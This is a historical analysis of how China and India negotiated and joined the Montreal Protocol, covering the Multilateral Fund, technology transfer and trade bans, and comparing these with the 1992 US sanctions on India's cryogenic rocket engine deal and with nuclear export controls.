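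During the conference, India's environment ministry proposed that India and China consult regularly, especially before either decided to join. China responded positively, and the two governments stayed in close touch through the London talks. Rajan relies on confidential sources for this, and he does not say that either government promised to wait for the other. India's foreign ministry supported the proposal partly because relations with China had not fully recovered from the 1962 border war and it hoped to improve them.

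China and India strengthened each other's bargaining position. Both had the technical ability and the home market to expand CFC production on a large scale, and rich countries knew it. If one had joined early on poor terms, the other would have had less leverage. The two governments cooperated to improve the terms on which they might join, not to manage without the treaty.

### The American reversal

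The agreement on a fund nearly collapsed in Geneva in May 1990, when the United States announced that it now wanted a programme inside the World Bank, using the Bank's existing money and nothing extra from donors. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency had wanted to go along with the other countries, but the White House overruled them. Some officials there feared that a separate ozone fund would lead to demands for a much larger one for global warming.

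No other delegation supported the United States. The Nordic countries and the European Community reaffirmed the agreed outline, and China joined the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, in a statement of dismay. Other rich countries privately told developing countries that they expected the United States to give way. Governments were preparing to adopt the changes in London as a single package, so a country could not accept the faster cuts without also accepting the fund.

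The remaining rich countries then dropped their resistance and agreed that developed members would have to contribute to the fund, while contributions from developing members would only "be encouraged". India's delegates were surprised to win this with so little argument. Rajan suggests that these countries wanted to make up for the American position, and that developing countries' payments would have been small anyway.

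The United States gave way about five weeks later, on 15 June according to Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, a legal commentary that draws largely on press reports. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, announced the change, although he had led the opposition to the fund. Members of Congress from both parties and the companies that made CFCs had pressed for it, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had appealed personally to President Bush.

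In London the Americans tried again to limit the fund, proposing voluntary contributions and more votes for large donors. The other countries quickly rejected both proposals, but the Americans did obtain a paragraph in the Amendment stating that the fund was "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental issues. Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, said soon afterwards that the new Protocol was an excellent model for such arrangements.

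In these weeks the United States came under more pressure than any other country, both from its allies and from India and China. So the dispute over the fund never became a contest between a united West and two countries it wanted to hold back.

### The clauses that India had attacked

The table compares India's proposals of 1989 with the text that members adopted in London.

| Subject | 1987 text | India's proposal | London text |
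|---|---|---|---|
| CFC exports to non-members | Banned for developing members from 1993 | Same rule for all members | Banned for all members from 1993 |
| Votes on further cuts | Two thirds of votes, representing half of consumption | No veto for rich members, or one for each side | Two thirds of votes, with a majority in each group |
| Withdrawal | Special four-year wait for developing members | Same rule for all members | Four-year wait for all members |
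| Limits on developing members | 0.3 kg ceiling, then cuts after a ten-year delay | None, with a review by 1999 | Ceiling and delay kept, with a review by 1995 |
| Money and technology | A general promise to cooperate | Specific arrangements in the text | A fund, and a promise to take "every practicable step" on technology |

The members made the export rule equal by extending the ban to rich countries. India gained no customers from this, since it would still have to stop selling to non-members once it joined. But the change made it harder to stay outside the treaty. Under the 1987 text, a non-member could have kept buying CFCs from rich members after 1992 if those members were willing to use up part of their own allowances. Under the new rule, no member could sell to it from January 1993. India's demand for fairness had therefore made the treaty more coercive. This mattered most to a country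 such as China, India's negotiating partner, which relied on imports for a large share of its CFCs. According to UNEP's record of the March meeting, one unnamed delegation reserved its position on the change until it could study the effects.

The new voting rule replaced a veto for the largest users with one for developed countries as a group and one for developing countries as a group. Suppose that 60 members, 35 developed and 25 developing, vote on a further cut. The proposal needs 40 votes, including at least 13 from developing members, so it fails if all 35 developed members but only five developing ones support it. Once approved, a faster cut in a chemical already on the list became binding six months later on every member, even those that had voted against it. To add a new chemical, members had to amend the treaty, and an amendment bound only the states that ratified it.

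Members also made the withdrawal rule the same for everyone by extending the stricter version to all. Under UNEP's *Article 19*, the current text of the clause, any member may give notice four years after taking on the first limit on CFCs, and its membership ends a year after it gives notice. Because the four years start when a member takes on that limit, rich members could give notice from July 1993, but a developing country that used its full delay would have to wait until 2003.

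The change that did most to remove the inequality in the original limits was a complete phase-out of CFCs, which India had not asked for. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) contains a new schedule under which rich members had to halve their CFC use by 1995, cut it by 85 per cent by 1997 and end it by 2000. Developing members would follow ten years later. The 1987 Protocol would have indefinitely left an American with well over a hundred times the allowance of an Indian. Under the London schedule, both allowances would fall to zero, and between 2000 and 2010 only developing countries could still use CFCs. Delegates from developing countries took little part in setting the dates and were willing to accept any schedule that came with a ten-year delay and a fund to pay for the phase-out.

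However, one older ground for suspicion remained, because rich members kept the extra production allowance, which could look like a market reserved for their chemical companies. The March working group had said that this extra output should be enough to "make the provision of new capacity in Article 5 countries unnecessary" (Article 5 countries were the developing members with the ten-year delay). It added that the amount would also depend on satisfactory arrangements for transferring the substitute technology.

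### The Multilateral Fund

The London conference set up an interim Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The text does not name those countries, but Gallagher writes that the negotiators clearly had China and India in mind. Talbot puts India's share of the extra money at $40 million. In Barrett's terms, this was a payment for joining, offered while the trade ban made staying out costly.

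The fund was small for the job. One of the studies for UNEP had estimated that developing countries would need $240 million to $300 million over the first three years, so even if China and India joined, the fund would only reach the bottom of that range. Maneka Gandhi complained that $40 million was far too little when refitting Indian industry might cost $600 million. India's costs would average $50 million a year over twenty years under the $1 billion estimate, while $40 million over three years is about $13 million a year. The comparison is rough, because India would not have to limit its CFC use until 1999 and could delay much of the spending. Developing countries also pointed out that taxes on CFCs would bring in $8 billion over the next five years.

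Developed and developing countries each got part of what they wanted on who should pay. Only developed members and a few better-off developing ones had to contribute, but their shares were based on the United Nations scale, not on past use of CFCs as developing countries had wanted. No country paid more than a quarter of the total. The United States owed $13.3 million a year, Japan $7.1 million, the Soviet Union $6.3 million and Britain $3.1 million. As the largest user of CFCs, the United States would have owed more under the developing countries' formula. Rich governments had avoided a formula that implied compensation, but according to UNEP, several of their delegates in London spoke of their countries' responsibilities under the "polluter pays" principle, which India's previous environment minister had quoted to them fifteen months earlier.

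The voting rules were unusually favourable to the recipients. An executive committee of seven developed and seven developing members decides how to spend the money. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. With all fourteen present, that means ten votes, including at least four from each group, so any four members of either group can block a proposal. In the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, by contrast, the main donors hold most of the votes. According to Rajan, one reason rich countries accepted equal representation so early is that when they agreed to it in March, they still expected every state to pay in.

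China and India could not sit on the first committee because they had not joined the Protocol. Its developing members were Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela, with Mexico as vice-chairman. Talbot adds that the United States earned a permanent seat by the size of its contribution. However, the committee's terms of reference do not mention a permanent seat, and they let each group choose its own members.

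### Technology: what governments promised and what companies kept

Technology transfer was the last question the ministers settled. Representatives of several multinational companies had said in May that the companies would transfer technology on purely commercial terms and attach whatever conditions they chose. Rich governments supported the companies, arguing that governments had no legal power to force a sale and that compulsion would discourage research. India, China and Malaysia insisted that their own duties under the Protocol should depend on receiving the technology. The rich countries feared that this condition would give every developing member an excuse not to comply.

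Developing countries had two good replies. The first was that they could hardly guarantee cuts that depended on technology transfer if rich governments could not guarantee that companies would transfer the technology. UNEP records the second, a delegate's complaint that rich countries had laws to stop the transfer of harmful technology but claimed they could not ensure the transfer of safe technology. The complaint was fair politically, but the two cases differ in law because forcing a firm to sell its technology takes its property, while forbidding an export does not.

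The language in London was harsher than any known from the year before. According to Talbot, delegates from India, Malaysia and other countries accused the United States of "economic imperialism" for making them abandon CFC technology that Americans had sold them, without guaranteeing access to the alternatives. Malaysia's representative, annoyed by the American position on the fund, spoke of "environmental colonialism". According to Rajan, Maneka Gandhi told a press conference that India would reject any deal that ruined its industry and left it dependent on substitutes bought from the North. Her statement came close to a charge of containment, but she was asking for the means to make the substitutes in India. Malaysia's representative wanted equal treatment in the negotiations. Better terms could satisfy both demands.

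On the last day, the ministers agreed on a new Article 10A. Under it, each member "shall take every practicable step" to ensure that the best available safe substitutes and related technologies reach developing members quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". The article does not require any government to override a patent, set a price or compel a company to grant a licence.

In return, developing countries obtained several new paragraphs in Article 5. The first states that their capacity to comply "will depend upon" the money and the technology. If a developing member has done all it can and still cannot meet its obligations because either has fallen short, it may notify UNEP's ozone secretariat. The members discuss the case at their next meeting, and until then they may not use the Protocol's non-compliance procedure against that country. Gallagher reports that India read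 this to mean it need not stop making CFCs if the technology did not arrive. But the procedure is suspended only until the meeting, and any extension needs separate majorities of the developed and developing members.

The fund dealt with part of the problem that Article 10A left open. It could pay for patents, designs and additional royalties, and for new plants to make substitutes, up to the capacity that a country lost when it converted or scrapped its CFC plants. This mattered to India, whose ambassador had warned in 1989 that Western companies wanted developing countries to use substitutes, not make them. Rich governments had refused to make companies give up their technology, but they had agreed to help developing countries buy it. Gallagher notes that much of the know-how had no valuable patent, but warns that the fund might subsidise industry in rich countries.

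Companies could still refuse to sell, however much money was available. Talbot writes that Western firms proposed joint ventures to make substitutes in India, and that DuPont would take part only if it was paid and kept control of the technology and of safety standards. India wanted partners that could export substitutes to other developing countries.

### A wider trade ban

The renegotiation kept the ban on trade with non-members and extended it to more chemicals. The London Amendment added ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, to the list of controlled chemicals. Members had to ban imports of these from non-members, and exports to them, within a year of the Amendment's entry into force. It took effect on 10 August 1992, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*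 (1993), so these bans were due by August 1993. Members also had three years from entry into force to list products containing the new chemicals, and five to decide whether they could restrict products made with them. The promise to "discourage" exports of CFC technology to non-members became a promise to do so "to the fullest practicable extent".

The Amendment also changed who counted as a non-member. Gallagher explains that, for any given chemical, the term now included a state that belonged to the 1987 Protocol but had not accepted the controls on that chemical. A government that joined the original treaty but not the London Amendment would be a member for the first five CFCs and a non-member for carbon tetrachloride. It would face the same choice again if members later added more chemicals, so joining once no longer secured a country's trade in every chemical that members might decide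 to control.

Gallagher thought the trade rules were still too weak. Members had not yet restricted products containing CFCs, and any member could opt out of the product lists by objecting to them. She also wanted a ban on selling obsolete CFC equipment to non-members.

China and India accepted the wider ban without recorded complaint. The members adopted the Amendment by consensus, and UNEP recorded comments on it only from these two countries, neither of which could vote. India's representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries, that the new one met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. China's said that the meeting had made useful progress and that he would recommend ratification. Maneka Gandhi went further in a newspaper interview soon afterwards, claiming that the rich countries had "agreed to all our conditions".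 In August she told India's upper house, more accurately, that India's stand on money and technology had been "largely accepted", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions*.

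## 1990 to 1992: why China and India joined

China joined the Montreal Protocol on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, and each accepted the London Amendment on the day it joined. These dates come from UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009), which reproduces the United Nations' treaty records. Pfluger mistakenly writes that China signed in June 1990 and India the day after, perhaps because delegates from both countries promised at the London conference that month to recommend the new terms at home.

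China accepted the London Amendment sooner than most of the countries that had negotiated its terms as members. Only Canada and New Zealand accepted it earlier. The United States and the European Community did so six months after China.

### The debate between China's ministries

The ministries that studied the costs and benefits of joining for China's cabinet disagreed about how the treaty would affect the industries they supervised. According to Zhao and Ortolano, the Ministry of Chemical Industry had the most to fear. Most of China's CFC plants were new, and the ministry expected that some would have to close and that imported substitutes would take their market. The State Planning Commission, which drew up the country's economic plans, also opposed joining at first because it doubted that China had the money or technology to replace CFCs and feared that the treaty would slow economic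 growth.

The Ministry of Light Industry wanted China to join the Protocol because it supervised the refrigerator factories, which would lose their customers in member countries if China stayed out. The ministry told the Planning Commission that giving up CFCs would do no serious economic harm as long as substitutes were available.

Zhao and Ortolano describe the ministries as "preoccupied with trade issues". Officials seem to have discussed the trade ban as a commercial problem, and one ministry used it as an argument against two others. The Planning Commission's worry about growth comes closest to a suspicion that the treaty would hold China back, but its complaint was that China could not afford to comply. There is no report that anyone in the debate accused the treaty's sponsors of wanting to weaken China.

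Some of the officials involved felt that China had an international duty to cut its use of the chemicals and could lead other developing countries in asking for help. The ministries finally agreed that the treaty must first guarantee aid, which met at least some of the objections of the chemical ministry and the Planning Commission. This condition did little harm to the refrigerator makers, because members did not have to ban products containing CFCs until May 1993.

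The ban on the chemicals probably threatened China more than the ban on refrigerators. China imported 40 per cent of the CFCs it used in 1991, and its imports of ozone-depleting chemicals rose in 1992 and 1993 as the economy boomed. From January 1993 no member could sell CFCs to a non-member, and by then all the largest producers were members. India could have kept supplying China if both had stayed out, but it could not have replaced the lost imports. Even at China's 1986 level of use, 40 per cent would have been more than 18,000 tons a year, and India had only about 8,000 tons of spare capacity in 1989.

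If China had stayed outside the Protocol, it would have had to build more CFC plants, which it was able to do. Domestic production rose enough in 1994 and 1995 to reduce net imports, and by 1997 imports supplied only 5 per cent of China's CFCs. The ban would therefore have caused a shortage at a very bad time, but only for a few years.

### What the fund and China's reputation added

Zhao and Ortolano call the Multilateral Fund "a driving force in China's ratification". They also call it the "dominant incentive", but in a passage about why China complied with the treaty after joining. The order of events supports both claims. China proposed a fund in May 1989, the members created one in June 1990, and China joined within a year.

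The Planning Commission and the chemical ministry had opposed joining, but afterwards they competed with the light-industry ministry to run the programme. The cabinet gave the job to the National Environmental Protection Agency instead. Ministries and companies that wanted money then pressed the agency to write the national plan that the fund required from every applicant. In 1996 the government still said it would meet its obligations provided "sufficient funds are made available".

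China evidently would not join without the fund, but that does not prove that it would have joined for the fund alone. The officials whom Zhao interviewed may also have overstated the importance of the money, because several worked for the environmental agency, whose ozone office managed the fund's projects and gained equipment, training and foreign travel from them.

China's reputation probably mattered less. According to Zhao and Ortolano, joining let China appear cooperative abroad and helped it keep a leading voice among developing countries. That had some value while Western governments still had sanctions on China over the killings in Beijing in June 1989, though Zhao and Ortolano do not make this connection. The ozone treaty was a cheap way to earn goodwill, since compliance would have only a modest effect on the economy and the fund would cover much of the cost. But China could have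 earned the same goodwill at any time since 1987, and it chose to hold out for better terms.

Concern about the ozone layer was not enough to make China join either. Pfluger quotes a spokesman for the environmental agency who said before China joined that the Chinese would "suffer the most" if the ozone layer broke down. He also said that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would continue to make the chemicals.

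Most plausibly, the fund determined when China joined, while the trade ban made it unlikely that China would stay out for good. The two also reinforced each other, because once the members had promised to pay the agreed costs of the switch, China would have had to find its own money and, from 1993, its own CFCs if it refused to join.

### How India received the London terms

The London deal was popular in India. Rajan reports that politicians of most persuasions welcomed it, and *The Statesman*, a respected newspaper, saw in it "a remarkable balance of self-interest and global responsibility". He finds that many people thought India had obtained the best deal it could. They accepted that the ozone problem needed a global solution, wanted India to look responsible abroad, and expected rich countries to restrict India's trade if it stayed out.

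Officials also liked the precedents, and thought rich countries would find it hard to refuse the same terms in later environmental treaties.

On 17 July 1990, less than three weeks after the conference, *The Economic Times* reported the remark by Maneka Gandhi, the environment minister, that India might have been "forced to sign it without any concessions" if it had waited several more years. As more countries joined, the members would have had less need to pay for India's signature, so its bargaining position was strongest while both India and China were still outside the treaty.

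This comes closer than any other known statement by either government to calling the trade ban coercive. But Gandhi used "forced" to describe something India had avoided by bargaining early. She thought the money offered in 1990 was far too little. The threat of the ban gave her government a reason to accept the terms anyway, but it did not make India join at once.

### The two-year delay

India joined the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs, on 18 March 1991, and took another fifteen months to join the Protocol. Rajan gives no reason for the delay. Politics is one likely cause, since India had three governments between the London conference and the date it joined the Protocol, and a severe balance-of-payments crisis in 1991.

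Pfluger suggests several other reasons India did not hurry. Small and informal businesses made up about two thirds of India's users of the chemicals, and the government was unsure how to find them or make them switch. Many were barely profitable and feared that the phase-out would bankrupt them. Indian environmental scientists preferred to spend their limited money on local pollution. India's environment ministry thought the phase-out would be costly, difficult and unpopular, while China's saw a chance to gain money and authority. So no strong group was pressing the Indian government to move faster.

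At first, India also lost little by waiting. It made most of the chemicals it used, and the ban on selling CFCs to non-members did not begin until January 1993. But India had a reason not to wait too long, because the fund's extra money for new members was part of a budget that ran only from 1991 to 1993.

By the middle of 1992 India had little time left before the export ban, and it was the only one of the developing world's four main CFC users still outside the treaty. Brazil had joined in March 1990, China in June 1991 and South Korea in February 1992. South Korea had once shown interest in buying India's surplus CFCs, but as a member it could not import them unless India joined too. Exports had also become more important to the Indian government, which was opening up the economy after the crisis. India's membership took effect on 17 September 1992, three and a half months before the ban.

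Excluding the successor states of Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, UNEP's list shows that only six states joined in the twelve months before India. Nearly 40 more joined between India's accession and the end of May 1993, by which time members had to ban products containing CFCs from non-members. Other factors may also have contributed to this increase, since the fund was already operating and the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro had ended only days before India joined. Still, the increase is what we would expect if Barrett is right, and it suggests that the trade deadlines influenced India's timing too.

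### How much the trade threat weighed with India

In *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of country studies for the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, Jha and Hoffmann conclude that the trade measures had only a limited effect on India's decision to join. Shipra Das, who wrote the chapter on that decision, interviewed twenty firms in the New Delhi region, as well as officials and trade associations. Das found that Indian firms bought most of their ozone-depleting chemicals in India and sold most of their products there too. Solvents, foams and aerosols, which had few links to foreign trade, accounted for almost three quarters of India's use of these chemicals in 1991.

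Das identified two groups that depended heavily on trade. Users of halon 1301 imported all of it, for fixed fire-fighting systems in places such as oil refineries, power stations and defence sites. CFC producers were building new capacity and planned to export about 70 per cent of its output. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners had less at stake, but they had begun to export to Indonesia, Zambia and the Middle East. They were growing by about 15 per cent a year, in a home market they thought was growing by no more than 10 per cent.

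Policy makers told Das that India joined because it expected to receive enough money and technology to switch away from ozone-depleting substances. The chapter calls these the main driving force and gives the trade measures a minor role.

The chapter's evidence that India's trade was only slightly exposed is convincing, but its evidence about motives is weaker. As it notes, "countries rarely admit that economic pressures forced them to participate". The people interviewed also had an interest in stressing the money. By December 1995 India had received only about $3 million of the $20 million the fund had approved for Indian projects. The chapter also argues that India joined only after the members had greatly enlarged the fund, but they agreed to the increase in June 1990, so it cannot explain why India joined in June 1992.

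Rajan gives the threat more weight. He finds that Indian policy makers were unsure whether it was wise to challenge a treaty that all the rich countries supported, and that they felt constrained by India's economic weakness. Pfluger calls the payments the dominant factor for both countries, but adds that India also joined to "avoid economic sanctions" and felt that pressure from developed countries threatened its sovereignty. Rajan is the better source, because he interviewed officials and used newspapers from the time, while Pfluger relies mainly on other scholars. But even Rajan's direct evidence of the fear is largely Gandhi's one remark.

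Das and Rajan disagree partly because they studied different things. Das looked at how much trade India had at stake around the time it joined, while Rajan looked at what officials thought rich countries might do to India later. A government can have little to lose now and still worry about the future, especially when its companies have just invested in exports. If India had stayed out, its new CFC plants would have lost most of their intended market, because most of the countries that might have bought from them were joining the treaty.

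The payment was also probably too small to explain the decision by itself. India could expect $40 million by the end of 1993, a small fraction of its costs, and nobody had fixed the size of later payments. Those were much smaller than India hoped. Jha and Hoffmann report that India's national plan put the cost at $1.964 billion, a figure the fund's committee never accepted, and that by July 1998 the fund had approved only about $49 million.

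However, the ten-year delay meant that joining cost India very little in the short term, so India did not need a large payment or a severe threat to make it worthwhile. The delay therefore mattered more than the debate over threats and payments suggests. India could protect its trade and claim its share of the fund years before it had to close any plants.

The trade ban was also less of a threat to Indian firms that used halon 1301 than it looked, because joining the Protocol did not guarantee their supplies. Germany, India's main source of the chemical, banned exports of it, and the price rose from $7–8 a kilogram in 1990–91 to $20–25 in 1995–96, even though India had joined by then.

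### Thailand and South Korea

Two other countries in the UNCTAD collection had much more at stake in trade than India did. The table compares all four.

| | China | India | South Korea | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the Protocol | 14 June 1991 | 19 June 1992 | 27 February 1992 | 7 July 1989 |
| Accepted the London Amendment | 14 June 1991 | 19 June 1992 | 10 December 1992 | 25 June 1992 |
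| Source of its CFCs | 40% imported in 1991 | Mostly home-made | 56% imported in 1991 | All imported |
| Main exports at risk | Refrigerators | CFCs, some refrigerators | 42.4% of electronics exports | About 20% of all export earnings |
| Ten-year delay on joining | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Money from the fund on joining | Yes | Yes | No, had to pay in | Fund did not yet exist |

*Dates from UNEP; the Chinese trade figures from Zhao and Ortolano, the others from Jha and Hoffmann.*

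Thailand is the clearest case of a country joining because of the ban. It made no CFCs and bought them mainly from Western Europe, Japan and the United States, whose governments had joined early. Its imports of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer, grew from about 2,000 tons in 1986 to almost 8,000 in 1990. Cleaning electronics and precision metal parts was the largest use of the chemicals. Thai factories exported close to 90 per cent of their electronics. The Thai chapter in Jha and Hoffmann concludes that fear of trade sanctions was the strongest reason for joining. Money from the fund cannot have been the reason, because Thailand joined almost a year before the members created it.

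The trade bans that Thailand feared were not yet due when it joined. Joining was also relatively cheap. Thailand had the ten-year delay, and many of the firms that used CFCs as solvents were foreign-owned, so they could get new methods from abroad. Some of them saved money. One large manufacturer of display tubes estimated that its unit costs fell by 10 per cent after it stopped using CFCs.

Malaysia and Brazil also joined before the fund existed, Malaysia in August 1989 and Brazil in March 1990. Both kept asking for better terms after joining, and Malaysia was among the harshest critics of the rich countries in London in the summer of 1990.

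South Korea had as much reason as Thailand to fear the ban, but it joined two and a half years later. Jha and Hoffmann take the late date as a sign that trade measures mattered less than people sometimes argue. The Korean chapter suggests that South Korea hesitated because it made much of its own CFC supply and its companies worried about the cost. The first reason does not fit the chapter's own figures, which show that South Korea produced 12,273 tons of CFCs in 1991 and imported 15,541.

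Cost is a better explanation. South Korea used 0.62 kilograms of the chemicals per person, twice the limit for developing countries, so it would get no ten-year delay and would have to contribute to the fund. One leading refrigerator company spent more than $130 million over three years on a plant for CFC-free models. South Korea stood to lose more by staying out, but that loss was less certain because members had not yet decided whether to ban goods made with CFCs, which included most of its electronics.

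South Korea used the time to prepare. Its government began a research programme on substitutes in December 1990 and passed a law to control the chemicals in April 1991. It joined in February 1992 without being granted a delay or a payment, which is hard to explain unless the trade measures mattered a good deal. According to the Korean chapter, the hope of obtaining new technology helped too. In 1993 South Korea cut its use to 0.29 kilograms per person, just under the limit for the ten-year delay. The members granted it the delay in 1994, and it accepted a recommendation not to draw on the fund.

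China and India depended less on this trade than Thailand or South Korea did. China needed foreign CFCs for a few years, and India mainly wanted customers for its new plants. The trade ban was therefore weakest against the two countries that the members most needed to bring in. The members probably could not have relied on the ban alone, which helps explain why they set aside extra money for China and India.

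### Pressure that both governments accepted

India saw the trade ban as at least partly coercive. Its officials expected rich countries to use the ban against them, as did many supporters of the London deal, and the environment minister said that India might one day have been forced to sign. But the government did not ask the members to drop the ban on imports from non-members, or refuse to negotiate while it was in place. It sought the best terms it could get for joining, and then did not hurry to join.

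The evidence on China is thinner. Its ministries studied the trade ban closely, and one wanted to join because of it, so the government knew that staying out would be expensive. No Chinese official is known to have called the ban coercion, in public or in the later interviews. The interviews are not conclusive, because by then China was receiving money from the fund and had little reason to complain about how it had come to join.

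Both governments felt pressure and accepted it, India more openly than China. They could do so without much embarrassment because they had first won changes to the treaty. Maneka Gandhi could tell Indian newspapers that the rich countries had agreed to all of India's conditions, which would have been much harder to claim if India had joined on the 1987 terms.

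## 1989 to 1997: how the same governments saw controls on weapons-related technology

A common explanation for the mild response to the ozone trade ban is that no great power was competing over refrigerants. China and India allow a test of this idea because, while they were negotiating and joining the Montreal Protocol, both also faced foreign restrictions on rockets, nuclear equipment, arms and chemicals. Since the governments and the period are the same, any difference in their reactions probably came from the goods or the restrictions.

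### India and the Russian rocket engines

On 11 May 1992, less than six weeks before India joined the Montreal Protocol, the United States imposed sanctions on the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) and the Russian space organisation Glavkosmos. ISRO had agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines, which burn gases liquefied at very low temperatures, from Glavkosmos, along with the technology for making them. India wanted the engines to lift heavy weather and communications satellites into high orbit. According to the US State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), the sanctions were a two-year ban on all US-licensed exports to the two organisations, all imports from them and all US government contracts with them.

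The United States based the sanctions on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), export guidelines that seven industrial democracies had announced in 1987 to slow the spread of rockets able to carry nuclear weapons. The MTCR is an understanding among suppliers rather than a treaty, and neither India nor Russia belonged to it. But American law required sanctions on organisations whose deals were inconsistent with the guidelines.

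The missile sanctions went much further than the ozone ban. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted only members' own trade with outsiders, and only in the controlled chemicals and related goods. An Indian firm could contract to build a CFC plant in Iraq without any penalty under the treaty. The missile sanctions punished a sale between two outsiders by cutting off goods unrelated to the engines. U. R. Rao, ISRO's chairman, said the sanctions would affect imports of half the electronic components ISRO needed, according to a press report that Sikh Heritage Education reprinted.

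India's parliament reacted furiously. On 12 May George Fernandes, an opposition member, told the Lok Sabha (1992), the lower house, that America had concluded "that India should not be allowed to make progress". He cited a Pentagon document that, he said, was meant to check India's "hegemonistic aspirations". In the terms used for the ozone treaty, he was accusing America of containment, because nothing India agreed to would have satisfied a country with that aim.

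Jaswant Singh, of the opposition Bharatiya Janata Party, called trade and technology the new "instrumentalities of coercion". He argued that Washington wanted to protect American companies and to push India towards the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In his view, Washington had no right to apply the MTCR to a country that had never accepted it, and had itself supplied Harpoon missiles to Pakistan.

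Members of the governing Congress party were hardly milder. Mukul Wasnik said that sanctions on trade and technology had replaced bullets and amounted to a war on India's sovereignty. A week earlier, when the sanctions were still a threat, Prithviraj Chavan had called the American warning "techno-terrorism". *Re: Transferring Russian Rocket Technology to India* (1992), the Lok Sabha's record of that debate, shows that he thought the warning was meant to weaken India's position in world trade talks and at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Chavan distrusted American motives in environmental negotiations too, but his government joined the ozone treaty days after the summit ended.

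Ministers were more restrained. Margaret Alva, who answered for the government on 12 May, promised to protect India's "freedom of choice" and national honour. She said that the space programme was peaceful, that the deal did not violate the MTCR, and that Indian scientists could meet the challenge. Members from several parties demanded that India cancel a joint naval exercise with the United States, but the two navies held it later in May. In July another minister, R. L. Bhatia, told parliament that the government "regretted" the decision, according to a second report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education.

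The contrast with the ozone treaty is therefore sharper among other politicians than among ministers, none of whom is known to have repeated Fernandes's charge. The government's complaints still differed from those it made in the ozone talks, where ministers had mostly asked rich countries for money and technology. Alva spoke of honour and freedom of choice and asked for nothing.

### Missiles, money and the way out

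Indians who attacked the sanctions usually denied that the engines had any military use, and they had a good case. Girilal Jain, a prominent journalist who thought India should support the ban, conceded that an engine needing three months of preparation "cannot possibly serve a military purpose". In *India should support US on rocket technology ban*, he suspected that Washington had a wider aim, and he saw the sanctions as part of a package.

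S. Chandrashekhar, an official in ISRO's launch vehicle office at the time of the deal, later said that it "clearly violated" the guidelines and that he had expected sanctions, but no one at ISRO would listen (The Week, *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR*, 2026). He and Jain could both be right, because the guidelines restrict rocket technology by what it could do, whatever the buyer intends.

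India's space and missile programmes also overlapped. Engineers had based the first stage of the Agni missile on a satellite launcher, and India carried out its second Agni test in the weeks after the sanctions. Down To Earth's *Rockets go ahead* (1992) reports that the United States had blacklisted six Indian programmes, two missiles and four satellite launchers. A government that wanted to slow Agni had some reason to watch all six.

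Rao said that the sanctions were based entirely on commercial considerations. Saifuddin Choudhury, an opposition member, pointed out in the Lok Sabha that the American company General Dynamics and a French competitor had bid for the same project in 1989. The American bid makes it unlikely that the engines themselves were the danger. But the State Department objected to the transfer of engine technology, and an offer to sell finished engines does not settle whether India should learn to make them.

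France's role also counts against a purely American commercial motive. Rao said that France had offered engines for 8 billion rupees and that India had turned them down as too expensive. The French manufacturer, SEP, denied making any offer. In a report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education, SEP's marketing manager said that the French government had refused clearance and that the company would reopen talks if India "signs the MTCR". On SEP's account, then, France blocked a sale from which a French company stood to profit.

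Joining the MTCR was a much harder way for India to escape the restriction than SEP's statement suggests. India could escape the ozone ban by joining the Montreal Protocol, but a state cannot join the MTCR just by depositing a document, because the existing members decide by consensus whom to admit. India became a member only in June 2016, according to a United Nations list of its commitments.

The United States offered India other ways to end the sanctions. In May 1992 it said that cancelling the deal could lead to a waiver. By March 1994 it had three conditions, which Bhatia set out in an answer to the Rajya Sabha (1994), the upper house:

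- India would give up further imports of production equipment and technology for the engines.
- It would assure Russia that it would use the engines only to launch satellites on one named rocket.
- It would adopt missile export controls consistent with the MTCR guidelines as national policy.

The third condition resembles the ozone treaty's requirements for new members, since it required India to follow the same rule as others. The first condition differs because India would have had to give up the technology it had contracted to buy even if it applied every guideline to its own exports.

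The Multilateral Fund could pay for Indian plants to make CFC substitutes, whereas the controls on rocket engines were meant to keep India from making its own. Russia eventually agreed to sell India seven engines but not the technology to make them, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. India then developed its own cryogenic engine and first flew it successfully in January 2014. One would expect a government that believes others are holding it back to respond this way, though India also needed the engine for commercial reasons.

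### Nuclear controls and the treaty behind them

Five weeks before the missile sanctions, 27 states meeting in Warsaw agreed to control exports of "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses but can also help make nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) called this the most important export control initiative of recent years. The same states also decided to withhold major nuclear supplies from any country that was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state and kept some of its plants closed to international inspectors. India was one of the few countries affected, and suppliers had formed the group because India exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

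India's objection went back to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. An Indian government paper from about thirty years later, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, argues that the treaty lacked a "balance of rights and obligations". It says India made clear it could not sign after the countries it had asked for security guarantees felt unable to give them. The paper criticises the treaty rather than the suppliers' controls, but the suppliers had adopted the same division between the five and everyone else, which India had long called discriminatory.

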